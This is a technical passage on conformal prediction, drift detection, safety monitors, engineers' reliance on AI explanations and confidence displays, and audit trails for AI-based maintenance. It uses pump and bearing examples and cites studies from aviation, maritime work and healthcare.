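When the output is a class instead of a number, the method returns a set of possible answers. For each label, the system subtracts the model's probability from one and keeps the label if the result is no higher than a threshold derived from past cases. The pump model could return "failing", "healthy", both or neither. "Both" means that the evidence is ambiguous, and "neither" means that the case looks unlike past examples of either class. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested such sets on 15 datasets in which one class is rarer than the other, and they treat any set without exactly one label as a case for a person.

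Railways have tried a version of this on point machines, the motors that move the rails at a junction. The tool in *Scalable, Technology-Agnostic Diagnosis and Predictive Maintenance for Point Machine using Deep Learning* (2025) calibrates with a 5% risk level. It shows the maintenance team the type of anomaly, a confidence level and the raw signal from the motor. Technicians can use the signal to form their own opinion.

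### 90% overall and 52% on rare faults

Suppose that a diagnostic system reaches its 90% target over 1,000 cases, of which 950 are common faults and 50 are rare ones.

| | Cases | True fault in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common faults | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Rare faults | 50 | 26 | 52% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The guarantee holds even though the list shown to the engineer leaves out the right answer for 24 of the 50 rare faults, because rare faults are too few to affect the total much. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026), a study of software that screens molecules for drug research, shows that the shortfall in coverage of the rare class equals the surplus on the common class multiplied by the ratio of common to rare cases. Here there are 19 common faults for each rare one, so a surplus of 2 percentage points on common faults offsets a shortfall of 38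 points on rare ones. On one heavily imbalanced set of molecules, coverage of the rare class was 4.2%.

The pumps are worse still, because a model that never raises an alarm would easily pass a 90% target.

Singh and colleagues found this on real equipment. One of their 15 datasets holds 76,000 records from Scania trucks, of which 1.7% involve a failed component in the air pressure system. With the standard method, the sets included the true answer for only 0.8% of the failures. Calculating a separate threshold for each class raised that to 89.8%, but it sent 34.1% of cases to technicians, or about 20 checks for every real failure. Even so, expected costs fell by 65.3% compared with a single cost-based alarm limit. The saving depends on the assumption that a missed failure costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and on the technicians' accuracy. Singh and colleagues estimate that sending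 cases to people stops saving money once people misjudge about 18% of them.

### Thresholds for rare faults

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires examples of each class. One round of the 1,000 pumps yields ten failing bearings, only one more than the nine needed for a 90% target. If a fault had only four past cases, the system would have to put it on every list, which would give the engineer no information about that fault.

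Researchers have proposed several compromises. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes grouping classes with similar past scores and giving each group one threshold, while classes too small to group get a threshold based on all the data. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees the average of the class coverages, counting each class equally. The system in the table scores 72% by that measure, so it would fail a 90% target. An average can still hide a weak class, because 99% on one class and 81% on the other also averages 90%. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) assigns thresholds even to classes with no calibration cases, but it guarantees only overall coverage. None of these methods can guarantee 90% coverage on a fault that the plant has never recorded.

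The same problem affects numerical forecasts. Boruah sorted steels into quarters by predicted strength, measured coverage in each, and repeated this on 50 random splits of the data. The strongest quarter matters most because engineers design with the tightest margins there. Widths are in megapascals (MPa), and the target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Coverage, all steels | Coverage, strongest quarter | Average width | Width, strongest quarter |
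|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 91.8% | 75.8% | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% | 73.9% | 72.8 | 89.1 |
| Conformal, scaled by expected error | 90.6% | 87.2% | 95.0 | 169.5 |
| Conformal, separate for each quarter | 93.0% | 93.5% | 106.5 | 200.5 |

The model's errors varied about 2.7 times as much among the strongest steels as among the rest, so a single margin was too wide for weak steels and too narrow for strong ones. Of the four methods, the Gaussian process, a statistical method that produces its own ranges, gave the narrowest ranges for strong steels, and those ranges missed the true value most often. Narrow ranges on a supplier's chart are therefore not evidence of quality.

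The third method trains a second model to predict the size of the error and scales the margin to match. This widens the ranges for steels with larger predicted errors without increasing the average width. The fourth method gives each quarter its own margin, so its coverage is the closest to equal across quarters. But each quarter had only about 22 calibration cases, and rounding up with so few cases explains why coverage was above the target in every quarter. It also explains part of the extra width.

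A buyer can ask for coverage in the groups where errors would do the most harm, but no method can provide it for every possible group. Boruah cites a 2021 proof by Barber and colleagues that, when the forecast is a continuous number, no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case without further assumptions about the data.

### When conditions change

If analysts can describe how conditions at the plant have changed, they can give more weight to past cases that resemble the present. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes this method, which weights each past case by how much more common its inputs are now than before. When the change is gradual and hard to describe, they can give more weight to recent cases instead.

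*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a limit on how much drift can cost. For its method, which checks each past case against a model trained only on earlier ones,

coverage ≥ 1 − 2α − (2/n) × (sum of the distances between past conditions and present ones)

Each distance runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for completely different ones. With a 90% target, the guaranteed minimum coverage is 80% without any drift and 70% with an average distance of 0.05, though actual coverage may be higher. The plant usually cannot measure these distances, so the formula is more useful for showing that mild drift has a limited effect on coverage than for calculating a figure to display.

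Another approach corrects the range as results arrive. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting system for networks of sensors, combines two such corrections. One recalculates the margin from the most recent errors only. The other, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the accepted miss rate after every outcome:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the last range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 0.10 and γ of 0.01, a miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.091, which widens the next range. A hit instead raises it from 0.10 to 0.101, which narrows the next range. Nine hits cancel one miss, so over a long run the ranges miss about 10% of the time for any sequence of data, exchangeable or not. *OmniST* produces wider ranges as a result.

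This suits sensor networks, where the true reading arrives within minutes, much better than it suits bearings. The result of a 40-day bearing forecast takes about 40 days to arrive, and it never arrives if a technician replaces the bearing on day 20. The long-run guarantee also allows several misses in a row just after a change, when the engineer most needs the range.

### Detecting drift

Someone also has to notice when conditions change. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) builds a drift detector into the conformal procedure. A plant can do a simpler check by comparing recent inputs with the training data. If 5% of the training readings came from pumps under high load, a round of 1,000 pumps should include about 50 under high load. A count of 90 would be far more than chance would explain, even if every reading were within its normal limits.

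Comparing inputs doesn't require waiting for outcomes, so it can give a warning within days, but it cannot show whether the model has become less accurate. A higher load may not reduce accuracy if the model learned to handle it well. A new grease, however, might let bearings fail at lower vibration than before, which would make the model less accurate without changing the mix of readings. To catch that, the plant needs to compare the model's outputs with what technicians find.

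EASA assigns part of this work to the company seeking approval, which should record operating data and check whether the inputs have drifted from the conditions it assumed during design. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by a safety consultancy for the UK nuclear regulator, notes that training on a narrow set of conditions may make a model more accurate at first but more vulnerable to drift.

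### Recognising an unfamiliar input

Drift concerns the whole stream of cases, but an engineer with one alarm needs to know whether the model can handle this pump today. That means checking whether the pump's data are inside the model's operational design domain. In objective EXP-05, EASA says a system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are inside that domain, in both range and distribution.

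The simplest check compares each reading with fixed limits. It catches a temperature of 400 °C but misses unusual combinations of readings. A hot bearing with very low vibration could pass because each reading is normal by itself, although almost no pump in the training data had both. The system can instead measure how far the pump's readings are from the most similar training cases and flag the pump if the distance is too great. An empty conformal set and strong disagreement among several models trained on the same data are also signs of an unfamiliar input.

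Any such check produces false warnings. If the limit lets through 99% of ordinary pumps, a round of 1,000 will produce about ten warnings for pumps the model handles well, as many as there are failing bearings. The system should not silence an alarm because the input looks unfamiliar. Failing bearings are rare and produce unusual readings, so some of the pumps flagged as unfamiliar will be the ones the plant wants to find. An unfamiliar case should go to a person with the model's output attached.

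The check can also miss cases that matter. The loose sensor that rattles against its housing produces vibration readings like those of an ordinary worn bearing, so the check does not flag them as unfamiliar.

### Adelard's three monitors

A monitor is a separate, usually simpler mechanism that checks an AI system against set limits. Adelard divides monitors into three kinds according to what they watch.

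| Monitor | What it checks | For the pump model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Inputs and operating conditions | Is this make, load and combination of readings within the design domain? | The domain can be hard to define in a form a machine can check |
| Health | The model's internal state | Is confidence low, or does the output change when readings change slightly? | It usually depends on the model it is meant to check |
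| Behaviour | Outputs | Has the forecast jumped from 40 days to 400 overnight? | A plausible wrong output passes |

An environment monitor works well when the limits are numbers. It is much harder to decide whether a picture meets the lighting conditions a camera system was designed for, an example Adelard gives. A detector trained to do this learns from the same data as the model, so it has the same gaps. Adelard therefore advises against relying heavily on detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and wants the hazard analysis to explore what happens when they fail. Sometimes a plant can change the surroundings instead, for example by installing lamps so that the light is always good enough. It can also restrict the system to a smaller domain that is easy to check, but this gives up some of the benefit of using AI.

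Adelard is just as sceptical of health monitors, and holds that nobody should read a confidence value from inside a model as a probability or use one in reliability calculations. This is too strict for a score that the plant has calibrated against its own outcomes, which does match an observed frequency. The advice is sound for a safety case, though, because even a calibrated score comes from the model and can fail when the model does.

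Behaviour monitors are the easiest to make independent. They can be ordinary interlocks that stop a valve from opening too far, or geofences that keep a vehicle inside an area. If the pump model were allowed to stop pumps, an interlock could prevent it from stopping one before the standby pump was running. EASA's EXP-06 calls for a related ability, to monitor whether outputs remain within the specified performance limits. Tighter limits on behaviour are safer but restrict what the AI can usefully do. In some applications, conventional software can check each output before anyone uses it, for instance by running a planned sequence of actions in a simulation of the plant.

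A monitor also needs a fallback for when it trips. Conventional equipment often switches to a backup, but a plant usually buys AI for tasks that conventional software can't do, so Adelard expects the fallback to be a person in most cases. Under EASA's objective EXP-19, the user should get information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to act on it. Under EXP-18, training and instructions should include procedures for responding when the system reports that it is outside its domain or has low confidence, so a warning alone is not enough.

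### Forecasting a hydrogen leak

A study of hydrogen leaks shows how these pieces might work together. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) designed an aid for control room operators who supervise the fuelling of ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations of 4% or more. If a sensor in the ship's tank connection space detects that concentration, an emergency shutdown closes the valves automatically, which is costly and disruptive. The sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physics simulation takes hours. A forecast within seconds would let operators intervene before the shutdown.

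When a sensor first detects hydrogen, seven small neural networks use the next ten seconds of readings from 29 sensors to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. The system averages their estimates and treats a wide spread between them as a warning. A Gaussian process then forecasts the concentration at any point in the space, including points without a sensor. It bases each forecast on similar past cases and gives a wider range when there are few of them.

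Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the system on 22 physical releases and 10 simulated ones in a channel 5.8 metres long and open at one end. The leak estimate was wrong by 0.052 grams per second on average, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. The concentration forecast was off by about 1.8 percentage points when the system was given the true leak rate, and by 2.5 points when it used the estimated rate, which is all that operators would have. The researchers point out that the 1.8-point error is close to the sensors' accuracy of 1 point. However, the 2.5-point error is more than half of the 4% limit at which the gas becomes flammable.

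The ranges were wider than they needed to be.

| Intended coverage | Actual coverage | Average width (percentage points of hydrogen) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 98.7% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 99.0% | 12.8 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 16.6 |

Flehmig and colleagues accept overcautious ranges because they are safer than overconfident ones. An earlier version, with a different assumption about measurement noise, gave narrower ranges that often missed the true concentration in large leaks. However, if a 3% forecast has a 90% range of average width, the range extends well past the flammable limit, so the operator cannot use it to conclude that the space is safe. The coverage figures also come from only four test releases. Those releases produced 14,694 readings, but readings from the same leak are far from independent.

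The most serious weakness is in handling large leaks. Few of the training releases exceeded 0.8 grams per second, and the networks severely underestimated leaks above 1.0. The second stage then forecasts too little hydrogen, and its range does not account for the error from the first stage. The system is therefore most likely to understate the danger when the leak is largest. A wide spread among the seven networks may give a warning, but networks trained on the same few large leaks can also agree on the same wrong answer. The design includes an input check and a monitor for unfamiliar conditions, but the researchers leave building both to future work. They call the results a proof of concept and do not consider the system ready for use on ships.

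They advise operators to be conservative when uncertainty is high and to trigger a safety measure, such as slowing the fuelling, turning on ventilation or starting water sprinklers, rather than hold back. The AI only recommends these steps. The emergency shutdown runs on conventional logic and closes the valves at the limit whatever the forecast, so a bad forecast cannot prevent it. The shutdown system is independent of the AI except that the AI receives copies of its sensor readings, so a sensor that wrongly reads zero would give both systems false data.

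The advice works because the cautious action is obvious and fairly cheap. With the bearing forecast of 28 to 52 days, the cautious action is also clearly to plan the replacement before day 28. The choice is less clear if the model has just flagged a pump that cools a reactor, since stopping the pump may be more dangerous than running a doubtful bearing for another day. The plant has to decide which action counts as cautious for each pump and write it into the procedures before a warning comes.

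## How engineers respond to explanations and confidence

A procedure for responding to warnings works only if the engineer on shift reads them correctly and gives them the right weight. Researchers have studied this by asking engineers what they want from an AI system, and by giving people systems that are sometimes wrong and counting the mistakes people make. The features people ask for do not always improve their decisions.

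### What engineers say they need

Seafarers are generally open to AI advice but fear becoming dependent on it. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports an online survey completed by 66 captains, deck officers and nautical students. Respondents assessed two possible collisions from chart images, first alone and then with a simulated assistant that showed how much speed and rudder had influenced its advice. They valued its help in understanding the traffic and reassuring young officers. They also worried that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic themselves, that faulty sensors or GPS jamming would lead to wrong advice, and that the assistant would add to the alarms on the bridge.

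Most respondents disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do. This is unsurprising, because their own assessments were mostly correct and all the assistant's advice was correct. The survey shows what seafarers fear about wrong advice, but it doesn't show how well they would spot it.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two of Project Bluebird's agents manage simulated traffic, so they could criticise mistakes the agents actually made. The agents were Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which plans the routes of all the aircraft together. For any aircraft, the display highlighted the others that limited its route, and it also showed Falcon's planned routes.

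The highlighting helped controllers work out why an agent had gone wrong. When Hawk treated a slower aircraft ahead as a risk, the controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots and concluded that Hawk was overcautious. Falcon's full plans contained more information, but one controller called them "a lot to interpret". Understanding an agent did not make the controllers trust it. They marked both agents down for work that fell short of professional standards, and became more negative when an agent repeated a mistake. These preliminary findings fit the view that controllers want reasons they can check against current traffic.

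Feature attributions often fail that test. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of AI systems for factory work, argues that data scientists can read attributions but operators can rarely act on them. Its example is a fatigue monitor that attributes a worker's fatigue score to chest movement and maximum heart rate. The supervisor still has to decide whether the worker needs a break.

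### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

An explanation can affect how much engineers trust a system, how often they follow it and how often they decide correctly. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Agreement is the share of a system's outputs that people follow. An engineer who replaces every flagged bearing agrees with the pump model's alarms 100% of the time but makes the right decision for 16% of them.

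To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the AI's output. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people watching for cyberattacks on drones, therefore records decisions before and after. It uses two rates:

- When the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the person switch?
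- When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the person hold firm?

If an explanation raises the switching rate but lowers the rate of holding firm, it has made people more likely to agree with the AI without making them better at telling good outputs from bad.

People can welcome an AI's explanations without accepting its advice more often. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 12 ward managers and four nurses accepted or declined six suggested changes to a hospital shift plan. In one version, each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Most comments on the reasons were positive, and several participants said they were more willing to act on the advice. Yet they accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence in their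 decisions hardly changed.

However, eye-tracking glasses showed that the median share of viewing time participants spent on the shift plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5% when reasons were on the screen. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons served as reassurance and partly replaced checking. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest effect on acceptance, but the change in gaze is a warning for pump rooms, where an engineer who reads "high vibration" on a screen may feel less need to go and measure it.

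### Heat maps in a factory and a hospital

The best evidence that explanations can improve decisions comes from two experiments with working professionals, both reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards and approved or rejected each one. Every worker saw a reference picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and about half also saw a heat map marking where the AI detected a possible defect. In the second, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with a score and with or without a heat map.

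The table uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective cases people caught and the share of sound cases they passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
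| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With the heat map, the factory workers became better at both parts of appropriate reliance. Their average was slightly above the 95.6% that the AI scored alone, and without the heat map they did worse than the AI. The evidence on catching errors is more limited than the percentages suggest. The AI's detection rates imply that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so each worker had five chances to overrule it correctly.

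The radiologists also became more accurate, but not better at catching the AI's errors, because the heat map made them agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy rose because the AI was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays, so extra agreement usually helped. They found no more lesions, but their false alarms fell from about 32% to 23% of the clear X-rays.

Such a gain depends on how often the AI is right. About 50 of the pump model's 59 alarms are wrong. Suppose engineers followed and overruled the alarms at the radiologists' rates.

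| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failing bearings replaced (of 9.5) | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Sound bearings replaced (of 49.5) | 20.9 | 24.4 |
| Correct decisions (of 59) | 35.4 | 32.9 |

The explanation would reduce the number of correct decisions but still save the plant about €23,000 per round, because a missed failure costs €40,000 and a needless replacement only €4,000. At the factory workers' rates, correct decisions would rise from about 52 to 57. Real engineers would respond differently from either group, since they would soon learn that most alarms are false. But the exercise shows why a supplier's claim that explanations raise accuracy may not hold for rare faults.

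### When explanations expose errors

Most explanation displays are meant to help people catch the system's errors. They can do this only if four things are true.

1. The explanation looks different when the output is wrong.
2. The engineer can see the difference.
3. The engineer knows something that the system does not.
4. There is time to use that knowledge.

The Siemens heat map marked the spot that seemed to deviate from a faultless board. If dust or poor lighting caused a false alarm, the worker could look at that spot and see that the component was fine. The explanations in an aid for airline pilots did not allow this kind of check. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 professional pilots chose diversion airports in a flight simulator. In one scenario, Hamburg closed because of a power cut and the system recommended nearby Hanover. The system marked problems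 such as bad weather in yellow and red, but it did not consider traffic. When Hamburg closed in real life, so many flights diverted to Hanover that it filled up. The colours would look the same whether or not Hanover had room, so pilots could not find the error by studying the explanation. The loose sensor on the pump creates the same problem, because the explanation that blames a worn bearing is calculated from that sensor's readings.

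The factory workers could compare the spot the heat map marked with a picture of a good board, which takes little training. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people recruited online, the heat map raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the workers. A marked patch on an X-ray is harder to judge, which may be why the radiologists accepted half of the AI's errors. Some of the nurses and planners did not notice the reasons on their screen.

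*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

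In one of the pooled experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same interface, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. An engineer in a pump room may have information the model lacks, such as a hand reading or a memory of last month's repair. Someone watching the same readings from a remote office, with no access to the pump or its history, has little basis for challenging the model.

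**Engineers need enough time to use an explanation.** The factory workers took about five seconds per picture with or without the heat map, and the radiologists about ten, so a heat map can be useful even when people work quickly. A page of text would take too long to read. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some pilots received hints about the surrounding airports throughout the flight, including before anything went wrong. Those who had both these hints and recommendations decided faster in the emergency. Several pilots with the hints had already prepared a plan, so they had less to work out under pressure.

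Because these conditions vary between tasks, an average over many experiments should show a weak effect, and it does. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. An October 2026 update limited to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. It links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but the link may reflect other features of the experiments that offered explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis to test. People and AI together still do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). AI agents selected and read the papers, with small human checks.

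### Showing confidence and uncertainty

A confidence display takes an engineer less effort to use than an explanation, but it only indicates when to be suspicious, not what is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its confidence change as conditions changed, and they had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

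The pump engineer who knows only that 16% of alarms are real is in the same position as the first group. With a calibrated score for each alarm, the engineer could respond as the second group did.

Rollwagen and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with 16 hospital staff, who used forecasts of care demand and staff absences with and without a shaded band for the 95% prediction range. Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it. They identified the days that needed action almost perfectly either way. But on questions about which days had the most or least certain forecast, average scores were between 0.28 and 0.50 out of 1. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even with a written note beside it, and one participant asked what to do with the uncertainty.

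Lower confidence is reasonable if the forecast really is doubtful, but here people became less sure because of a display that many had misread, and their confidence was unrelated to how well they answered. The pilots had much more practice, and an approach gave them prompt feedback on their choice. They also had an obvious way to use low confidence, which was to reconsider, while the planners had to invent one, such as scheduling spare staff on uncertain days.

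*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms, which state how likely they are to be correct, with plain yes/no alarms while participants also did a second task. People trusted the graded alarms more, complied with them more often and did better on both tasks. Being able to check alarms against the raw data improved responses to both kinds, but checking hurt performance on the second task only with yes/no alarms. Presumably people with graded alarms spent their checking time where it was needed.

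The best number of alarm levels is less clear. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* cites research that favours three levels, but student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* did no better with three than with two.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias does the most harm when the output is wrong, and the amount of harm depends partly on how the output is worded. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display that gave commands. Accurate information improved performance with either display. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with a display performed worse than those with no aid, and performance fell most with commands and in unfamiliar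 icing conditions. The paper recommends status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable. No pump model is, so the recommendation applies to them too.

Correct advice can also narrow people's attention. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) tested 47 people on three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half had an AI system that suggested the cause and the control setting. The AI group reacted and recovered faster, reported less workload and followed the prescribed actions more accurately, but scored lower on measures of situation awareness (knowing what is going on in the plant). Plant recovery was about the same in both groups, and the group without AI was rated higher on overall performance. Eye tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestion and less at the procedure.

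These are differences between averages in a small sample, and simulator volunteers are often not operators. Most of the 92 participants in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), another formaldehyde plant experiment, were master's students in chemical engineering. Still, in a control room, faster work does not make up for lower awareness if the AI does not recognise the next fault.

People can also adjust a system until it supports their own view. Zhang and colleagues let pilots edit the criteria behind the recommendations. Some pilots whose favourite airport was missing relaxed the criteria until it appeared, then took this as confirmation, although it showed only that the airport met the looser criteria. Still, pilots did not simply follow the recommendations. In the Hamburg scenario, 31 of the 32 came up with their own options, including all 16 who received recommendations.

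### Designing the pump alarm

The experiments support wording that describes the machine's condition and that engineers can check. They tested few of these exact phrases, so a plant should test its display with its own engineers.

| Less useful | More useful | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Replace bearing" | "Bearing may be failing. Measure vibration by hand." | A wrong command to replace costs €4,000, and a needless check €400 |
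| "Confidence 0.81" | "About 4 in 5 pumps with this score had a failing bearing" | It states what the number means |
| "Vibration: 0.55" | "Vibration at the drive-end bearing is high" | A technician can check it |
| "40 days", with a shaded band | "Plan the replacement before day 28" | Planners misread the width of a band |

Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and others in which a frequency format, like the one in the second row, helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. The figure of four in five pumps must come from the plant's own records.

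If an engineer has days to check a bearing, the system can ask for the engineer's own view of the pump before it shows the model's. Zhang and colleagues report that delaying a recommendation like this reduces over-reliance but that people dislike it. The delay also lets the system record the engineer's view before and after seeing the model's, which is needed to calculate how often engineers change their view and how often they keep it. Under time pressure the delay is unacceptable. It is better to show trends during normal running, so that the engineer already knows how the pump has been behaving when an alarm sounds.

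**Detail on request.** The alarm should show one reason and the reading behind it, and engineers should be able to open the full attribution, past readings and similar cases in one step. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent that divides information this way. Its designers built a replay of every conflict the agent detected and the strategy it chose, for use in training and reviews, because they think showing this much in routine operations would burden controllers. Another useful rule, from the formaldehyde system, is to show an exact control setting only if it falls within the range given by a separate probabilistic model, and otherwise to show the procedure and the range.

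Engineers need training on cases where the model is wrong, including a loose sensor and a score that came from the logger type. Practicing only on correct alarms teaches them to agree with the model. The form of the explanation also affects learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Among 628 participants, these improved people's ability to decide without the AI, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and did not make decisions with the AI less accurate. Contrastive explanations are one way to address the seafarers' worry about junior officers.

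**False alarms.** People who get many false alarms start to ignore all alarms, which Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey call the cry wolf effect in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. Missed faults are also a problem. The student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* complied less as false alerts became more common, but the study concludes that some extra false alerts are worth accepting to avoid misses, and performance was good with four false alerts for every miss. The pump model's ratio is much higher, at 99 false alarms for every missed bearing.

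A higher alarm limit would lower that ratio, but it would also miss more faulty bearings. The costs do not justify this, because checking all 59 alarms by hand costs €23,600 and prevents failures that would cost about €380,000. It is better to keep every alarm and grade it, so that the likeliest faults appear at the top of the list and a score of 0.05 does not trigger the same loud signal as one of 0.95. The list can also show what technicians found at the last round of checks. An engineer who has just opened a dozen sound pumps has good reason to doubt the next alarm, and needs to know that about one in six has been real.

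## Audit trails

An audit trail is the time-ordered record of what the system did and how people responded. A plant needs a record of past alarms and what technicians found before it can tell its engineers that about one alarm in six has been real. The audit trail also has to make sense to people who were not there, such as an investigator who has never visited the plant and cannot question a technician who retired two years ago.

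### Debugging logs, explanations and monitoring

Programmers keep a debugging log to find out why software failed. It collects error messages, and many systems delete it after a few days. The pump model's 50 or so false alarms would not appear in such a log, because the code ran as intended each time.

One log can serve both debugging and auditing if it holds enough information. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European text of a draft international standard on logging, lists both among the uses of AI logs. The draft defines auditability as the ability to collect evidence about a system's operation and use, and to make it available for an audit. Some auditors come from outside the organisation, so people other than the programmers have to be able to read the evidence.

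An audit trail records the explanation that the engineer saw, along with the readings and model version it was based on. An analyst needs the readings and model version to test the explanation for faithfulness years later, or to calculate a new one by a better method.

A monitor can raise a warning within seconds, and the audit trail should include every warning. The trail does not react to anything, but people who study it later may find a trend that never crossed a limit.

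### Three uses for the record

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the 2024 document that also sets the objectives for explanations, distinguishes three uses.

| Who analyses the record | Purpose | What the record must allow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation that uses the system | Checking that daily use is safe and that precautions work | Detecting a departure from expected behaviour, with its nature, time and severity; following trends | Engineers have stopped checking alarms by hand |
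| The developer | Assessing the system's safety in service | The same | A new lubricant has changed the readings |
| Official accident investigators | Reconstructing the events before an accident | An accurate sequence of inputs and outputs; signs that cooperation between user and system had broken down; unexpected behaviour | A pump has seized and caught fire |

Under objective EXP-09, the developer should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the user. Under EXP-08, the recorded data should also include the results of the monitors that check inputs, outputs and confidence. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue at least until the system stops.

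EASA treats retrieval as seriously as recording. The people entitled to the data should get all of it promptly, with the tools and documents to convert it into a form that a person can analyse. For accidents involving airborne systems, EASA also wants a crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power. The two everyday uses do not need such a recorder. The AI system does not have to do the recording itself, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder. A dedicated recorder also makes sense in a plant, because a fault that stops the AI should not stop the recording.

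The record may need to include voice communications or images of the user's workstation to show that cooperation had broken down. Collecting these is much more intrusive than storing pump readings.

If a model checks 1,000 pumps and raises 59 alarms, a plant that stores only alarms has no record of the other 941 results. If one of those 941 pumps seizes, investigators will want to know what input the model received and why it raised no alarm, so the plant has to record every result.

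### One alarm, field by field

The record below covers the false alarm that the loose vibration sensor caused. The limits follow from the plant's costs.

| Field | Entry | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 09:42:07 UTC | Did the alarm come before or after the pump's other troubles? |
| Source | Pump 417, drive-end bearing | Which machine was it, and which work orders belong to it? |
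| Inputs | Vibration 9.6 mm/s; bearing temperature 84 °C | Was the output reasonable for these readings? |
| Sensor status | Both signals in range; vibration sensor last inspected 12 May | Was the fault in the pump or in the sensor? |
| Versions | Model 3.2; data processing 1.7 | Would the present system do the same? |
| Output | Alarm: bearing may be failing | What did the system conclude? |
| Confidence score | 0.81 | Was this a borderline case? Are the scores calibrated? |
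| Limits in force | Check from 0.01; replace above 0.90 | Why did the system advise a check and not a replacement? |
| Monitors | Inputs inside the design domain | Had the system warned that it might not cope? |
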